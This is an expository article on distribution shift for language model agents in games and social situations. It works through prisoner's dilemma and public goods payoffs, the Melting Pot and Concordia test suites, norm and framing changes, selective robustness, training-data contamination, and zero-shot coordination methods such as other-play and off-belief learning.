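# Distribution shift in social situations for language model agents

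## Games, partners and what it means for a test to differ from training

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which an AI system is trained or tested and those in which it is later used. Most of the older research on it concerns systems that classify images or text. Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text how to continue or respond to it, now also act on people's behalf, sometimes in situations involving other parties with their own aims. An agent that cooperated throughout its development may encounter a partner who exploits cooperation, a task with different rewards, or a community with unwritten rules. Researchers ask whether the agent's behaviour stays the same after such changes. They also have to ask whether it should, because some changes alter the right action.

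The vocabulary for this comes from machine learning and from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Distribution shift in ordinary machine learning

A system that learns from examples receives pairs of an input x, such as a photograph, and the right answer y, such as "cat". The distribution p(x, y) describes how often each pair occurs. It is the product of two factors: p(x), which describes how common each input is, and p(y | x), which describes how likely each answer is given the input. Either factor can change between training and use.

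Statisticians call it covariate shift when the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The cartoons look very different from the photographs, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat". *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis, writes this shift as a change from p(x)p(y | x) to q(x)p(y | x), where q is the new input distribution.

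The relation between input and answer can change instead. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a translation system that learned one region's usage will choose the wrong word in another, even for the same sentence. Here p(x)p(y | x) becomes p(x)q(y | x), which is called concept shift. "Robustness", in the sense of giving the same answers as before, is good when the shift is to cartoons but not when it is to another region, where a good system changes its answers.

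In an extreme case of distribution shift, photographs of cats and dogs stay the same but every label flips, so cats now count as dogs. Dive into Deep Learning points out that the inputs give no way to tell this case from the original one. No method can adapt without new labels or an assumption about how the old and new distributions relate. Social situations pose a milder version of this problem, because a partner's intentions and a community's rules are often invisible until somebody acts.

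### What a language model agent does in a game

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt how they act. A language model agent, in their account, consists of a language model plus a harness: ordinary computer code that writes the prompt (the text that goes into the model), processes the answer, calls other software and keeps track of what has happened so far. The model therefore meets a game only through what the harness passes to it, which is usually text. New rules, new partners and a new story all arrive by the same channel.

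*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) includes a small test of distribution shift, in which agents play much the same game with new partners. Each agent first played ten rounds of a contribution game in a fixed group. In each round, the prompt contained the rules, the agent's current wealth and feedback on the previous round. The agent produced written reasoning, a forecast of the average share the other players would contribute, and its own contribution as a share of its wealth. Every three rounds it also summarised its recent reasoning, and the harness included the summary in later prompts. For the test, the experimenters moved each agent into a single eleventh round with nine strangers. They removed the contribution history and kept only the agent's last summary of its beliefs.

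The agent under test is the focal agent. Every other player is a partner, including players whose interests conflict with the focal agent's.

### One prisoner's dilemma, worked through

A payoff table lists what each player gains for every combination of choices. In the table below, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The focal agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

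| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Focal agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Focal agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the focal agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the partner defects, the focal agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives a higher score in both cases, so the focal agent does not need to guess what the partner will do. The partner has the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

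Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy alone. A player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can move from 3 to 5 by defecting. Any game has this structure if the payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, where T (here 5) is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R (3) the reward for mutual cooperation, P (1) the punishment for mutual defection and S (0) the payoff of the lone cooperator. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, wanted people to write stories with this structure. They found numbers awkward for this, so they described it in words: both parties prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, each prefers to defect whatever the other does, and the advantage one party gets from defecting comes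 at the other's expense.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The public goods game extends this conflict to larger groups. Suppose ten players each have 10 tokens and can put any number into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all ten, regardless of who contributed. If everybody contributes everything, each receives 20. If one player contributes nothing and the rest contribute everything, that player keeps 10 and receives 18 from the pot, for a total of 28. Each token contributed returns only 0.2 to its owner, so self-interested players contribute nothing and end with 10. People in laboratory experiments usually contribute something, though contributions tend to fall over successive rounds.

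All this holds for a one-shot game, which the players play only once. Repetition changes the incentives because a player can respond to a partner's defection in later rounds. Much also depends on how the repetition ends. If both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the tenth. Cooperating in the ninth then can't secure cooperation in the tenth, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out this argument, known as backward induction, and adds that people in long games of fixed length mostly ignore it until the last few rounds.

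The argument starts from a known last round, so it doesn't apply without one. Suppose that after every round there is a chance d of another, and that the partner plays tit for tat, which means it cooperates first and then copies the focal agent's previous move. Constant cooperation earns 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − d). Constant defection earns 5 once and then 1 a round, for a total of 5 + d/(1 − d), which is less than cooperation earns when d exceeds one half. Above one half, the focal agent can exploit this partner better by alternating between defection and cooperation. This earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − d²), which is more than constant cooperation earns until d reaches two thirds. Above two thirds, no strategy earns more than constant cooperation. With the same payoffs, defection is therefore best for players who meet once, but cooperation can be best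 for players who expect to meet again.

### The same game, changed in four ways

Suppose developers tested a focal agent only in the repeated version of the game, with d = 0.9 (ten rounds on average) and tit-for-tat partners. The agent cooperates every time and scores well. How it behaves and scores after that depends on which of these conditions change.

**A new partner.** The rules and payoffs stay put and somebody else sits down to play. The expected totals for three simple strategies are these:

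| Focal agent's strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

In the developers' tests, an agent that always cooperates and an agent that plays tit for tat behave identically and score 30 each. Only a partner who defects separates them, and then the first scores 0 and the second scores 9. No row of the table is best in every column. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no strategy comes out on top against every group of competitors. Tit for tat won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, but it finished fourteenth out of fifty in the closest re-run, some twenty years later, against a different set of entrants. In *Scalable Evaluation of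 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a test suite on this fact, keeping familiar rules and bringing in unfamiliar partners.

**New payoffs.** Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the game, so the agent should play as before. If the temptation instead falls from 5 to 2, a player whose partner cooperates earns 3 by cooperating and only 2 by defecting. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual defection, and the difficulty is whether the players trust each other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If the payoff for mutual defection rises from 1 to 4, defecting still earns each player more, but both players now also do better when both defect than when both cooperate, so cooperating out of habit no longer serves their shared interest. Raising the temptation to 7 has a less obvious effect. The game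 is still a prisoner's dilemma by the definition above, but two players who take turns defecting average 3.5 a round, more than the 3 they earn by steady cooperation.

**A new norm.** *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions that everyone can observe. A forbidden action remains physically possible, but the agent's task reward is reduced by a penalty whenever the community sanctions it. If the one-shot game is played in a community that fines defectors 3 points, defecting on a cooperator brings 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 for cooperating, and defecting on a defector brings 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 for cooperating. Cooperation is then the better choice against either kind of partner, as it is for any fine above 2. A new norm differs from a change of payoffs in what the agent knows. The fine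 could be added to the payoff table, but a newcomer may have only the old table and must work out the fine by watching who gets punished or by being fined. Norms need not favour cooperation. If the two players are shops and "cooperate" means keeping prices high together, the community may well punish exactly what the agent did in its tests.

**New wording, or a new cultural setting.** In one example from Chan and colleagues, the players are Microsoft and Apple, and cooperating means sharing patents. If the story preserves the payoffs and everything else that bears on the choice, an agent with unchanged aims should choose as it did before, as in the cartoon cat example. Preserving all of this is harder than it looks. Large firms in one industry normally deal with each other for years, so a reader may take the patent story for a repeated game unless the text rules that out. Chan and colleagues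 therefore asked their writers to explain why the two parties would meet only once, or why they would meet again.

A new cultural setting can change more than names. Suppose people in one place open with a favour to a stranger, while people in another wait for the stranger to go first. The payoff table is the same in both, but an agent could reasonably expect different first moves and respond differently to them. The new setting then also involves new partners or a new norm, which makes it more like the soft drinks example than the cartoons example. A tester who sees behaviour change between the two places has to know whether the partners or the norm changed, or only the names, before calling it a failure.

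### Partners who react

Partners respond to what an agent does, whereas a cartoon shown to an image classifier stays the same whatever the classifier answered last. Suppose two focal agents each play ten rounds against the same tit-for-tat partner. The agent that always cooperates observes ten cooperative moves. The agent that always defects observes one cooperative move and nine defections, and might conclude that its partner is hostile. The test conditions were identical, but each agent's own moves determined nine of the ten moves it observed.

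Researchers in robotics ran into a simpler form of this problem earlier. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) studies programs that learn to copy an expert, for instance at steering a car in a racing game. The program's actions affect what it observes next, which violates the usual assumption that examples are independent draws from one distribution. One steering mistake can take the car to a stretch of road that the expert's demonstrations never covered. Social situations are harder because other people and agents have their own interests and can adapt to what the program does, while the road cannot.

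People study the systems they deal with and slowly change their behavior over many encounters. *Dive into Deep Learning* imagines a lender whose model has found that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants catch on and all wear Oxfords, without becoming any more creditworthy. *Performative Prediction* (2020) mathematically analyzes such cases, in which a prediction changes the distribution of the thing it predicts. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Retraining on the new data gives a new θ and therefore a new D(θ), so the retrained model may again face data unlike the data it was trained on. The researchers look instead for models that do well on the distribution that deploying them produces.

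Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, apply the idea to agents that interact with other agents. They use the term "endogenous non-stationarity" for cases where deploying a policy (a rule for choosing actions) leads others to adapt, and their adaptation changes how the environment behaves or what it rewards. In the worked game, an agent that always cooperates earns 30 against tit-for-tat partners. When those partners discover that it never retaliates, each can raise its own total from 30 to 50 by defecting throughout, and the agent's total falls to 0 even though nothing outside the game has changed. An agent that plays tit for tat gives its partners no such reason to switch, since constant defection would cut their totals from 30 to 14. The size of the distribution shift therefore depends partly on the policy being tested.

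Trivedi and colleagues go further and argue that the more aggressively a system exploits past regularities, the faster others will adapt and make those regularities useless. This is plausible, and the shoes illustrate it, but theirs is a position paper and does not measure how quickly partners adapt to language model agents. Their distinction between static and dynamic evaluation is useful however quickly that happens. In a static evaluation, the distribution of test situations is fixed in advance, independently of the agent. In a dynamic one, it depends on the agent, because the partners update their strategies in response to what the agent does. A test against tit for tat counts as static here, because tit for tat responds to moves but never revises its rule. Partners with fixed rules make a test easy to repeat and to compare across agents, but the test then leaves out what people would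 learn to do to the agent after a month. Using partners who learn would include this, but two agents with different scores may then have faced quite different opposition.

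## How a change in a social situation is defined

To say that a social situation has changed, a tester has to decide which parts of it count and which of those may differ between training and test. In Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues kept the world the same and changed only the other players. The Concordia contest, a later test for language model agents, started with the same division between the world and the other players, then applied it less strictly.

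### Melting Pot

Melting Pot tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward. Each scenario combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the map, objects, rules and rewards, and developers may train their agents on it for as long as they like. The background population is a set of players prepared by the testers, which the agents first meet in the test.

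In the substrate Clean Up, for example, players earn reward by picking berries. The berries grow poorly if the river gets too dirty, but nobody earns reward for cleaning it. Agents that train together may end up with some cleaning while others pick. The testers then put these agents among players with other habits, such as a bot that cleans only while others are cleaning. The score is the average reward of the focal agents, leaving out the bots.

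Scenarios also differ in the ratio of focal agents to bots, with focal agents in the majority in some and in the minority in others. Leibo and colleagues explain this with the example of a manufacturer of self-driving cars, which can't know whether its cars will be a few among many human drivers or most of the traffic. Other scenarios have no bots, and copies of a single agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everybody behaved that way. For example, a berry picker who never cleans can do well among cleaners but will do badly among copies of itself.

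In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. They also gave players roles, which differ in what the player can see and do. Developers know which roles exist, but not which combination of roles or how many players the test will contain. Agapiou and colleagues write that the suite mainly measures social generalisation, since the agents already know their physical surroundings.

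This was partly a choice and partly a technical limit. A Melting Pot agent learns to map one substrate's observations to that substrate's actions. Other substrates can have different observations and actions, so the agent can't simply be moved to them. A language model agent's observations and actions are all text, so the same agent can take part in situations as different as joining a strike and haggling over fruit.

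### The Concordia formalism

Concordia is a program that runs such situations in text. Language models play the characters, and a "game master" decides what happens when they act and tells them what they observe. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, set out a formal version of the test before running a contest based on it.

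A substrate is a tuple E = ⟨S, O, A, p⟩. S is the set of possible states of the world, O contains what the players can observe, and A contains what they can do. The function p takes the current state and everybody's actions, and gives the probability of each possible next state and of what each player then observes. In the substrate about a labour dispute, the state would include the current wage and who is on strike, and the actions would include striking and working. Game theorists call this a partially observable stochastic game because no player sees the whole state and chance affects what happens. Smith and colleagues leave rewards out of the substrate, whereas Melting Pot includes them.

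A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and actions. The testers supply a background strategy, ρ, and the agent under test uses the focal strategy, π. A scenario is G = ⟨E, ρ, m⟩, where the mode m is either resident or visitor. Most players use π in a resident scenario and ρ in a visitor scenario, and the minority use the other strategy.

The score s(G, π) measures how well the focal strategy does in that scenario. Smith and colleagues classify the strategies available in each substrate as cooperative or non-cooperative, and score the agent by the proportion of players who end up cooperating together. This avoids weighing one player's gain against another's. But the designers must know in advance what cooperation looks like, so an agent that finds a good arrangement nobody thought of may get no credit for it.

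The two modes test three properties that Smith and colleagues want cooperation to have. It should resist non-cooperative strategies, remain stable where it can, and change only when there is a better pattern of cooperation to adopt. A resident scenario with an uncooperative minority tests resistance, because the focal agents have to keep cooperating with each other without letting the newcomers exploit them. If the minority is cooperative, the same mode tests stability. A visitor scenario among cooperators tests whether an agent can recognise and join a pattern it didn't start. For example, if the workers in a factory always vote before they strike, a newcomer who walks out alone on the first day is willing to sacrifice for the group but isn't yet cooperating with it.

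In this notation, a distribution shift is a move from one set of scenarios ⟨E, ρ, m⟩ to another while π stays fixed. Between development and the final evaluation, the contest changed the time and place of the story, the number of players and the background strategies. Several contestants reported that their agents scored markedly lower in the final evaluation, but because these things changed together, one can't tell from the scores alone which change was responsible.

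### Four parts of a scenario

It helps to separate the changes by dividing a scenario into four parts: rules, payoffs, partners and description. Rules correspond to E, and partners to ρ and m. Payoffs are separate from rules because the same rules can have different payoffs. The description is a separate part because a language model agent learns about the other parts through words. The distribution over these four parts differs between training and later use. A pure shift changes the distribution of only one part, much as covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not how labels depend on them.

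| Part that changes | Example, starting from a repeated prisoner's dilemma | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Two firms share patents instead of two players choosing moves | Acts as before |
| Payoffs | The temptation to defect falls from 5 to 2 | Works out the best action again |
| Partners | A constant defector replaces a tit-for-tat player | Notices, and adapts |
| Rules | The players meet once instead of many times | Plans for the new horizon |

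*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact definition for the first row. A new framing is payoff-equivalent if each old action matches exactly one new action and every combination of matched actions gives every player the same payoff as before. For example, "cooperate" can become "share the patent" only if sharing while the other firm withholds gives the same payoff as cooperating with a defector did.

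Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, define a situation more generally as e = (x, z), where x is everything that affects how good an action is to the person judging the agent, and z is everything else, such as whether a player's name is "Employee 47" or "Player A". If there is exactly one best way to act for each x, an agent that always acts in the best way will behave identically in any two situations with the same x. A change of behaviour between two such situations is therefore evidence that the agent did not act in the best way in at least one of them.

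The condition that there is one best way to act is hard to meet in games with several players. In the stag hunt in the second row of the table, the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 1 + q, so cooperation is better only when q is above one half. A label can change q even though it can't change the payoffs. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people cooperated at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market. An agent that expects its partner to read the same label may therefore have a good reason to act differently when the label changes. Strictly, the label then belongs to x, because it carries information about the partner.

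The payoff row excludes mere rescaling, which *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) describes as writing the same game in different units. People often react when the actual stakes change. In a collective-risk dilemma, for example, a group must reach a common target to avoid a shared disaster. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites earlier findings that human groups mostly succeed when the risk is high.

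### Where norms and cultures fit

The table has no row for norms because a norm doesn't belong to any one part of the situation. The partners uphold it, their punishments for breaking it change the payoffs, and the description may state it. Conventions are even harder to place. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, define a convention as the outcome that everyone expects in interactions where two or more actions would do equally well. Driving on the left is a convention, and a payoff table doesn't show which side a country has picked.

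Testers can therefore change a norm in different ways. In Melting Pot's visitor scenarios, the norm changes only through the partners' behaviour, and the focal agent has to infer it by watching them. An experimenter can instead state the new rule in the prompt without having any partners act on it. Culture raises the same difficulty because names and habits can change separately. A test that only translates the prompt into Japanese may not predict how the agent behaves among partners with new habits.

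It is also less obvious what the agent should do. Following every local norm is a poor policy, as the earlier case of two shops that keep prices high together shows. Before following a norm, the agent should have evidence that it is in force and that it covers the agent's own role and decision. Smith and colleagues' third property adds that a change should bring better cooperation, so a cooperative agent shouldn't start cheating because those around it cheat. This doesn't rule out the shops' arrangement, in which the two cooperate well at their customers' expense, so another condition is needed. A score based only on the players would miss the harm to customers. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring how the focal agents affect the background players' rewards and how equally those rewards are shared. That would detect harm to the background players, but not to people outside the game.

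### Staying the same and changing in the same test

*A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel, 2026) uses the term "selective robustness" for two combined requirements. An agent should be insensitive to rewording that keeps the meaning, and it should respond, in a direction fixed beforehand, to changes that matter for the decision. Neither requirement is enough alone, because an agent that always picks the first option is unaffected by rewording, and an agent that reacts to every change also reacts to the changes that matter.

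The experimenters tried this on two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. The model managed emergency supplies for Hospital A and chose whether to transfer a batch to Hospital B or keep it, while B's manager faced the same choice. The payoffs were the standard prisoner's dilemma values of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In one version of the scenario, a shared regional arrangement covered both hospitals, and in the other, each hospital had its own local arrangement. The experimenters expected more transfers under the regional arrangement. They wrote each scenario in four formats (two in prose, one in bullet points and one as a table) and with five kinds of added context, and asked each model ten times for every combination.

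The table below shows three of the five contexts. "Rewording" is the average difference in the probability of a transfer between the standard prose and the other formats. "Arrangement" is how much more likely a transfer was under the regional arrangement. Both are in percentage points. Ideally, rewording is low and arrangement is clearly positive.

| Added context | Sol: rewording | Sol: arrangement | Terra: rewording | Terra: arrangement |
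|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 33.9 | 19.8 | 38.6 |
| Unrelated office details | 14.2 | 6.7 | 15.4 | 23.7 |
| A stated duty to follow the shortage procedure | 3.9 | 92.0 | 15.0 | 77.1 |

With no added context, the format of the text affected Sol's behavior as much as the arrangement between the hospitals did. When the duty was stated, format had almost no effect and the arrangement almost entirely determined Sol's behavior. Terra still had a large weakness with one paraphrase. Under the local arrangement with the duty stated, that paraphrase led to transfers 89.9% of the time, compared with at most 0.9% for the other three formats.

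The payoffs never changed in this experiment. A tester who counted only the payoffs as relevant would have to call Sol's 92-point swing a failure, while Greiche and colleagues count it as a success. Dong and colleagues' x depends on who is judging, and most people would probably want a hospital manager to care which procedure applies. The experiment is small, though, covering one decision and two related models. No independent readers checked that the four formats meant the same thing, and the prompts with the duty also contained more detail about the arrangement, which may have made the duty stand out. There are also no human answers for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether a 92-point swing is too large.

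The table also shows that a single robustness score would hide how much a model responds to the arrangement itself. Terra is equally robust to rewording with the unrelated details and with the stated duty, at about 15 points each, but its response to the arrangement is three times as large with the stated duty. A robustness score can also hide how much a model responds to payoffs. In older results that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reconstructed from published charts, GPT-3.5 was more robust to a change of story than GPT-4, largely because it hardly responded to the game. In the business version of the story, GPT-4 cooperated 0% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 100% of the time in a game where cooperating is always best, while GPT-3.5's rate rose only from 9% to 19%.

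Counting every change that shifts behaviour is misleading in a similar way. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve small open-weight models through five kinds of game and found significant shifts in 64 of 182 comparisons. Behaviour shifted in only 8 of the 71 comparisons that presented the same information differently, and in 56 of the 111 that changed the content or the set-up. In one of those 8, listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 points. The 111 comparisons aren't a clean measure of healthy responsiveness either, because they combine changes to the social situation, such as selfish personas and larger groups, with lower sampling randomness and an instruction to reason step by step, which leave the situation the same.

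### Nobody outside knows what the model has seen

All these definitions compare a later situation with training. In Melting Pot the comparison is exact, because the developers trained on the substrate and never on the bots. A language model's training text almost certainly includes textbooks on the prisoner's dilemma and may include the test itself, but people outside the company that built the model can't check. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, note that strictly guaranteeing a test is new would require data that played no part in building the model, which they consider impossible in practice, even for models whose weights are public. Researchers therefore use substitutes for knowing that a situation is new, and each substitute supports a different claim.

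**Held-out scenarios** are new to the people who built the agent. In the Concordia contest, every team used the same language model, Google's Gemma 2, and submitted only the code around it, so the hidden scenarios could show whether a team had tailored its code to the public ones, but not whether Gemma's training data included similar situations. Hidden scenarios are also often similar to the public ones. For the 2023 Melting Pot contest, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (*Melting Pot Contest*, 2024) deliberately built the 51 hidden scenarios to resemble the practice ones. Teams also received scores on 12 of the 51 for ten days and could adjust their agents before the final ranking, so those 12 were only partly held out.

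**Random generation** makes it unlikely that a model has seen a particular game before. Manning and Horton defined a population of 883,320 games in advance and tested on a random sample. The sample average then estimates the population average with a known margin of error. This works even if some games had leaked into training, because leaked games appear in the sample about as often as in the population. However, the estimate applies only to that population, and changing the numbers in a game doesn't make the underlying problem new. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) generates its conditions by program and concludes that memorisation doesn't help. That is convincing for memorised answers to particular items, but one of its four games is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and general advice on playing it is easy to find.

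**Material newer than the model** can't have been in its training text if the developer's stated cutoff date is right. Recency is the strongest evidence that exact wording or recent events are new to the model. It is weaker evidence for social dilemmas, because a story written yesterday about two firms and a patent may have the same structure as thousands of older ones. Filtering old material out of training doesn't solve this problem either. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrased or translated test items get past the usual filters and still raise scores.

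**Asking the model** whether it recognises the test is easy. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in its September 2026 version, gave six frontier models the instructions from 576 published social simulations. The models correctly identified the study's purpose in 65.2% of cases, and in about 84% for strategic games and social dilemmas. Older models did so in 50.8% of cases, but on a smaller set of studies, so the different material may explain part of the increase. These results make it hard to believe that a standard game is unfamiliar to a current model.

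A model can recognise a game without playing it from memory. Researchers have disagreed about whether models play the naming game from memory. In this game, pairs of agents try to choose the same name, and a whole population can end up sharing one. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg showed that a language model given the instructions recognised a coordination game, and argued that the shared names might only reproduce known results. Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that the models they questioned identified it as a two-player game, while most of the published research on it concerns populations. Small committed groups could also overturn a settled name, which should not have happened if the models were following a fixed script. Bin Tareaf's results support the general point made by Flint Ashery and colleagues, since whether a model could name the experiment predicted none of his behavioural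 measures.

He also used a more direct method, changing the payoffs so that the remembered answer was wrong. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People often reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so rejecting any offer below 40 earned more than accepting it. Only one of the twelve models used 40 as its threshold. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was close to the human one and it lost points. The same model defected in 32% of final rounds in a version of the repeated dilemma where cooperating was best in every round, as if defecting in the last round still earned more. The models in this test were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and frontier models may do much better.

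Tests that compare the same agent before and after one part of a scenario is changed require less knowledge of the training data than the other tests. The tester can establish whether the agent's behaviour changed, and whether it should have, without knowing what the model was trained on. The training data matters for the further claim that the changed scenario was new to the model.

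## Unfamiliar partners who share the agent's goal

When two players receive the same reward, neither gains by exploiting the other, but new partners still often misunderstand each other. Agents that play a cooperative game almost perfectly with copies of themselves can score close to zero with an agent from a separate training run for the same game.

### How self-play produces private codes

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) starts from a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. They score only if they pull the same lever, which earns 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The nine look alike, so two strangers who each pick one of them match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Only the 0.9 lever stands out, so two careful strangers should both pull it.

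Self-play training, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, leads agents away from that lever. The copies match on one of the other nine levers by chance, earn the point, and pull the one they matched on more often, until they collect the full point every time. Another training run settles on a different lever, also by chance. Each convention works as well as any other, and nobody can tell from a run's own score that the choice was arbitrary.

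Cross-play brings the problem to light by pairing agents from separate runs. Write R(a, b) for the average total reward when agent a takes the first role and agent b the second. Then:

- the self-play score of agent i is R(i, i)
- the cross-play score of agents i and j is ½ [R(i, j) + R(j, i)]

The second formula averages over both ways of assigning the roles. The cross-play gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score over all pairs of different agents. If each self-play run settles on one of the nine good levers at random, the self-play score is 1, the cross-play score is about 0.11 and the gap is 0.89. Agents that all pull the 0.9 lever have no gap. Zero-shot coordination is the task of playing well with an unfamiliar partner who shares the agent's goal at the first meeting.

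Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, gives each copy its own random relabelling of whatever is interchangeable in the game. A copy can't learn to rely on "lever 4" if its partner's lever 4 is a different lever, but the 0.9 lever remains recognisable under every relabelling. They tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everybody's cards except their own. The team has to play cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25, and players use a limited supply of hints to tell each other which cards have a certain colour or number.

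In the card game Hanabi, agents trained by a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 points with partners from the same training run, but 2.52 with partners from other runs. In one pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this as "play your second card". Randomly relabelling the colours during training raised the average score across runs to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also had to predict which cards were playable. This method requires designers to specify what is interchangeable, and it doesn't remove every private code. One agent still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that relabelling can't disrupt because it doesn't depend on which colour is hinted.

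Another approach is to train the agent with a varied population of partners instead of copies of itself. The same team tried this in Hanabi and got poor cross-play scores. Population training also takes a lot of compute, and its success depends on which partners the population contains.

### Cat and Dog

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a game small enough to solve by hand. Alice sees a cat or a dog, each equally likely, and Bob, who is behind a wall, tries to name it. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice changes the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses the pair 5 points, or end the game and take 1 point. Bob then names the animal, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and takes 0.5.

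Let q be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice means it. Signalling then has an expected score of 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10, which is 0 if Bob is equally likely to read the light either way. Removing the wall gives a certain −5 + 10 = 5, so signalling is better only when q exceeds three quarters. Bob faces a similar choice, and he should take the 0.5 if he can't interpret the light.

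The best action therefore depends on the partner. Removing the wall wastes 5 points if the agent and its partner have already agreed on a code. But an agent that keeps signalling to a stranger as it did in training is making a mistake, even though the rules and payoffs haven't changed.

Agents trained by self-play all signalled with the bulb. When Hu and colleagues paired ten of them across training runs, about half the pairings earned 10 and the rest −10. Agents trained with their own method, off-belief learning, earned 5 in every pairing. Such an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they had been chosen at random, but still expects sensible moves from now on. A lit bulb therefore tells it nothing, while seeing the animal through the gap in the wall is informative no matter who opened the wall or why. A second-level agent interprets past moves as if one of these first-level agents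 had made them, and each higher level does the same with the level below it. Higher-level agents can therefore infer something from each other's moves, and because every run starts from the same random player, the runs should in theory arrive at the same interpretation.

### Language models in nine small games

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested language models on Cat and Dog and eight other small games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (November 2026). In one game, the players have to swap ends of a tunnel that has a stretch too narrow for two. In another, a bridge collapses if both players stay on it too long. A third repeats a version of Cat and Dog for ten rounds. The researchers built two kinds of agent. A text agent receives the rules, its role and the history in a prompt, and answers with one action. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program that plays both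 roles. The researchers instructed both kinds to aim for a high score with independently made partners.

As text agents, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 failed too often in seven of the nine games, although each was playing with a second copy of the same model. Two copies can fail because they have not been trained to play the game together, and each improvises from the prompt for its own role. In Cat and Dog, Grok ended with zero points or fewer in 53% of games and GPT-5.2 in 9%. Hayler and colleagues expect almost no failures in games this simple, so they judge that Grok also failed too often in the ten-round version, where it failed in only 4% of games and averaged 95.8 points out of 100.

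The models' written reasoning shows how a game goes wrong. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that neither code was better than the other, then chose "light on" for the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that a light naturally meant a dog. Gemini used its code consistently, so it did well with another Gemini but badly with other models. Grok 4.1 Fast turned on the light no matter which animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to tell which animal it was.

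GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the prompt said that its partner was an identical copy. With a copy, it turned the light on for both animals, so the light did not distinguish between them. Signalling to a copy would have been sensible if GPT-5.2 had used a stable code.

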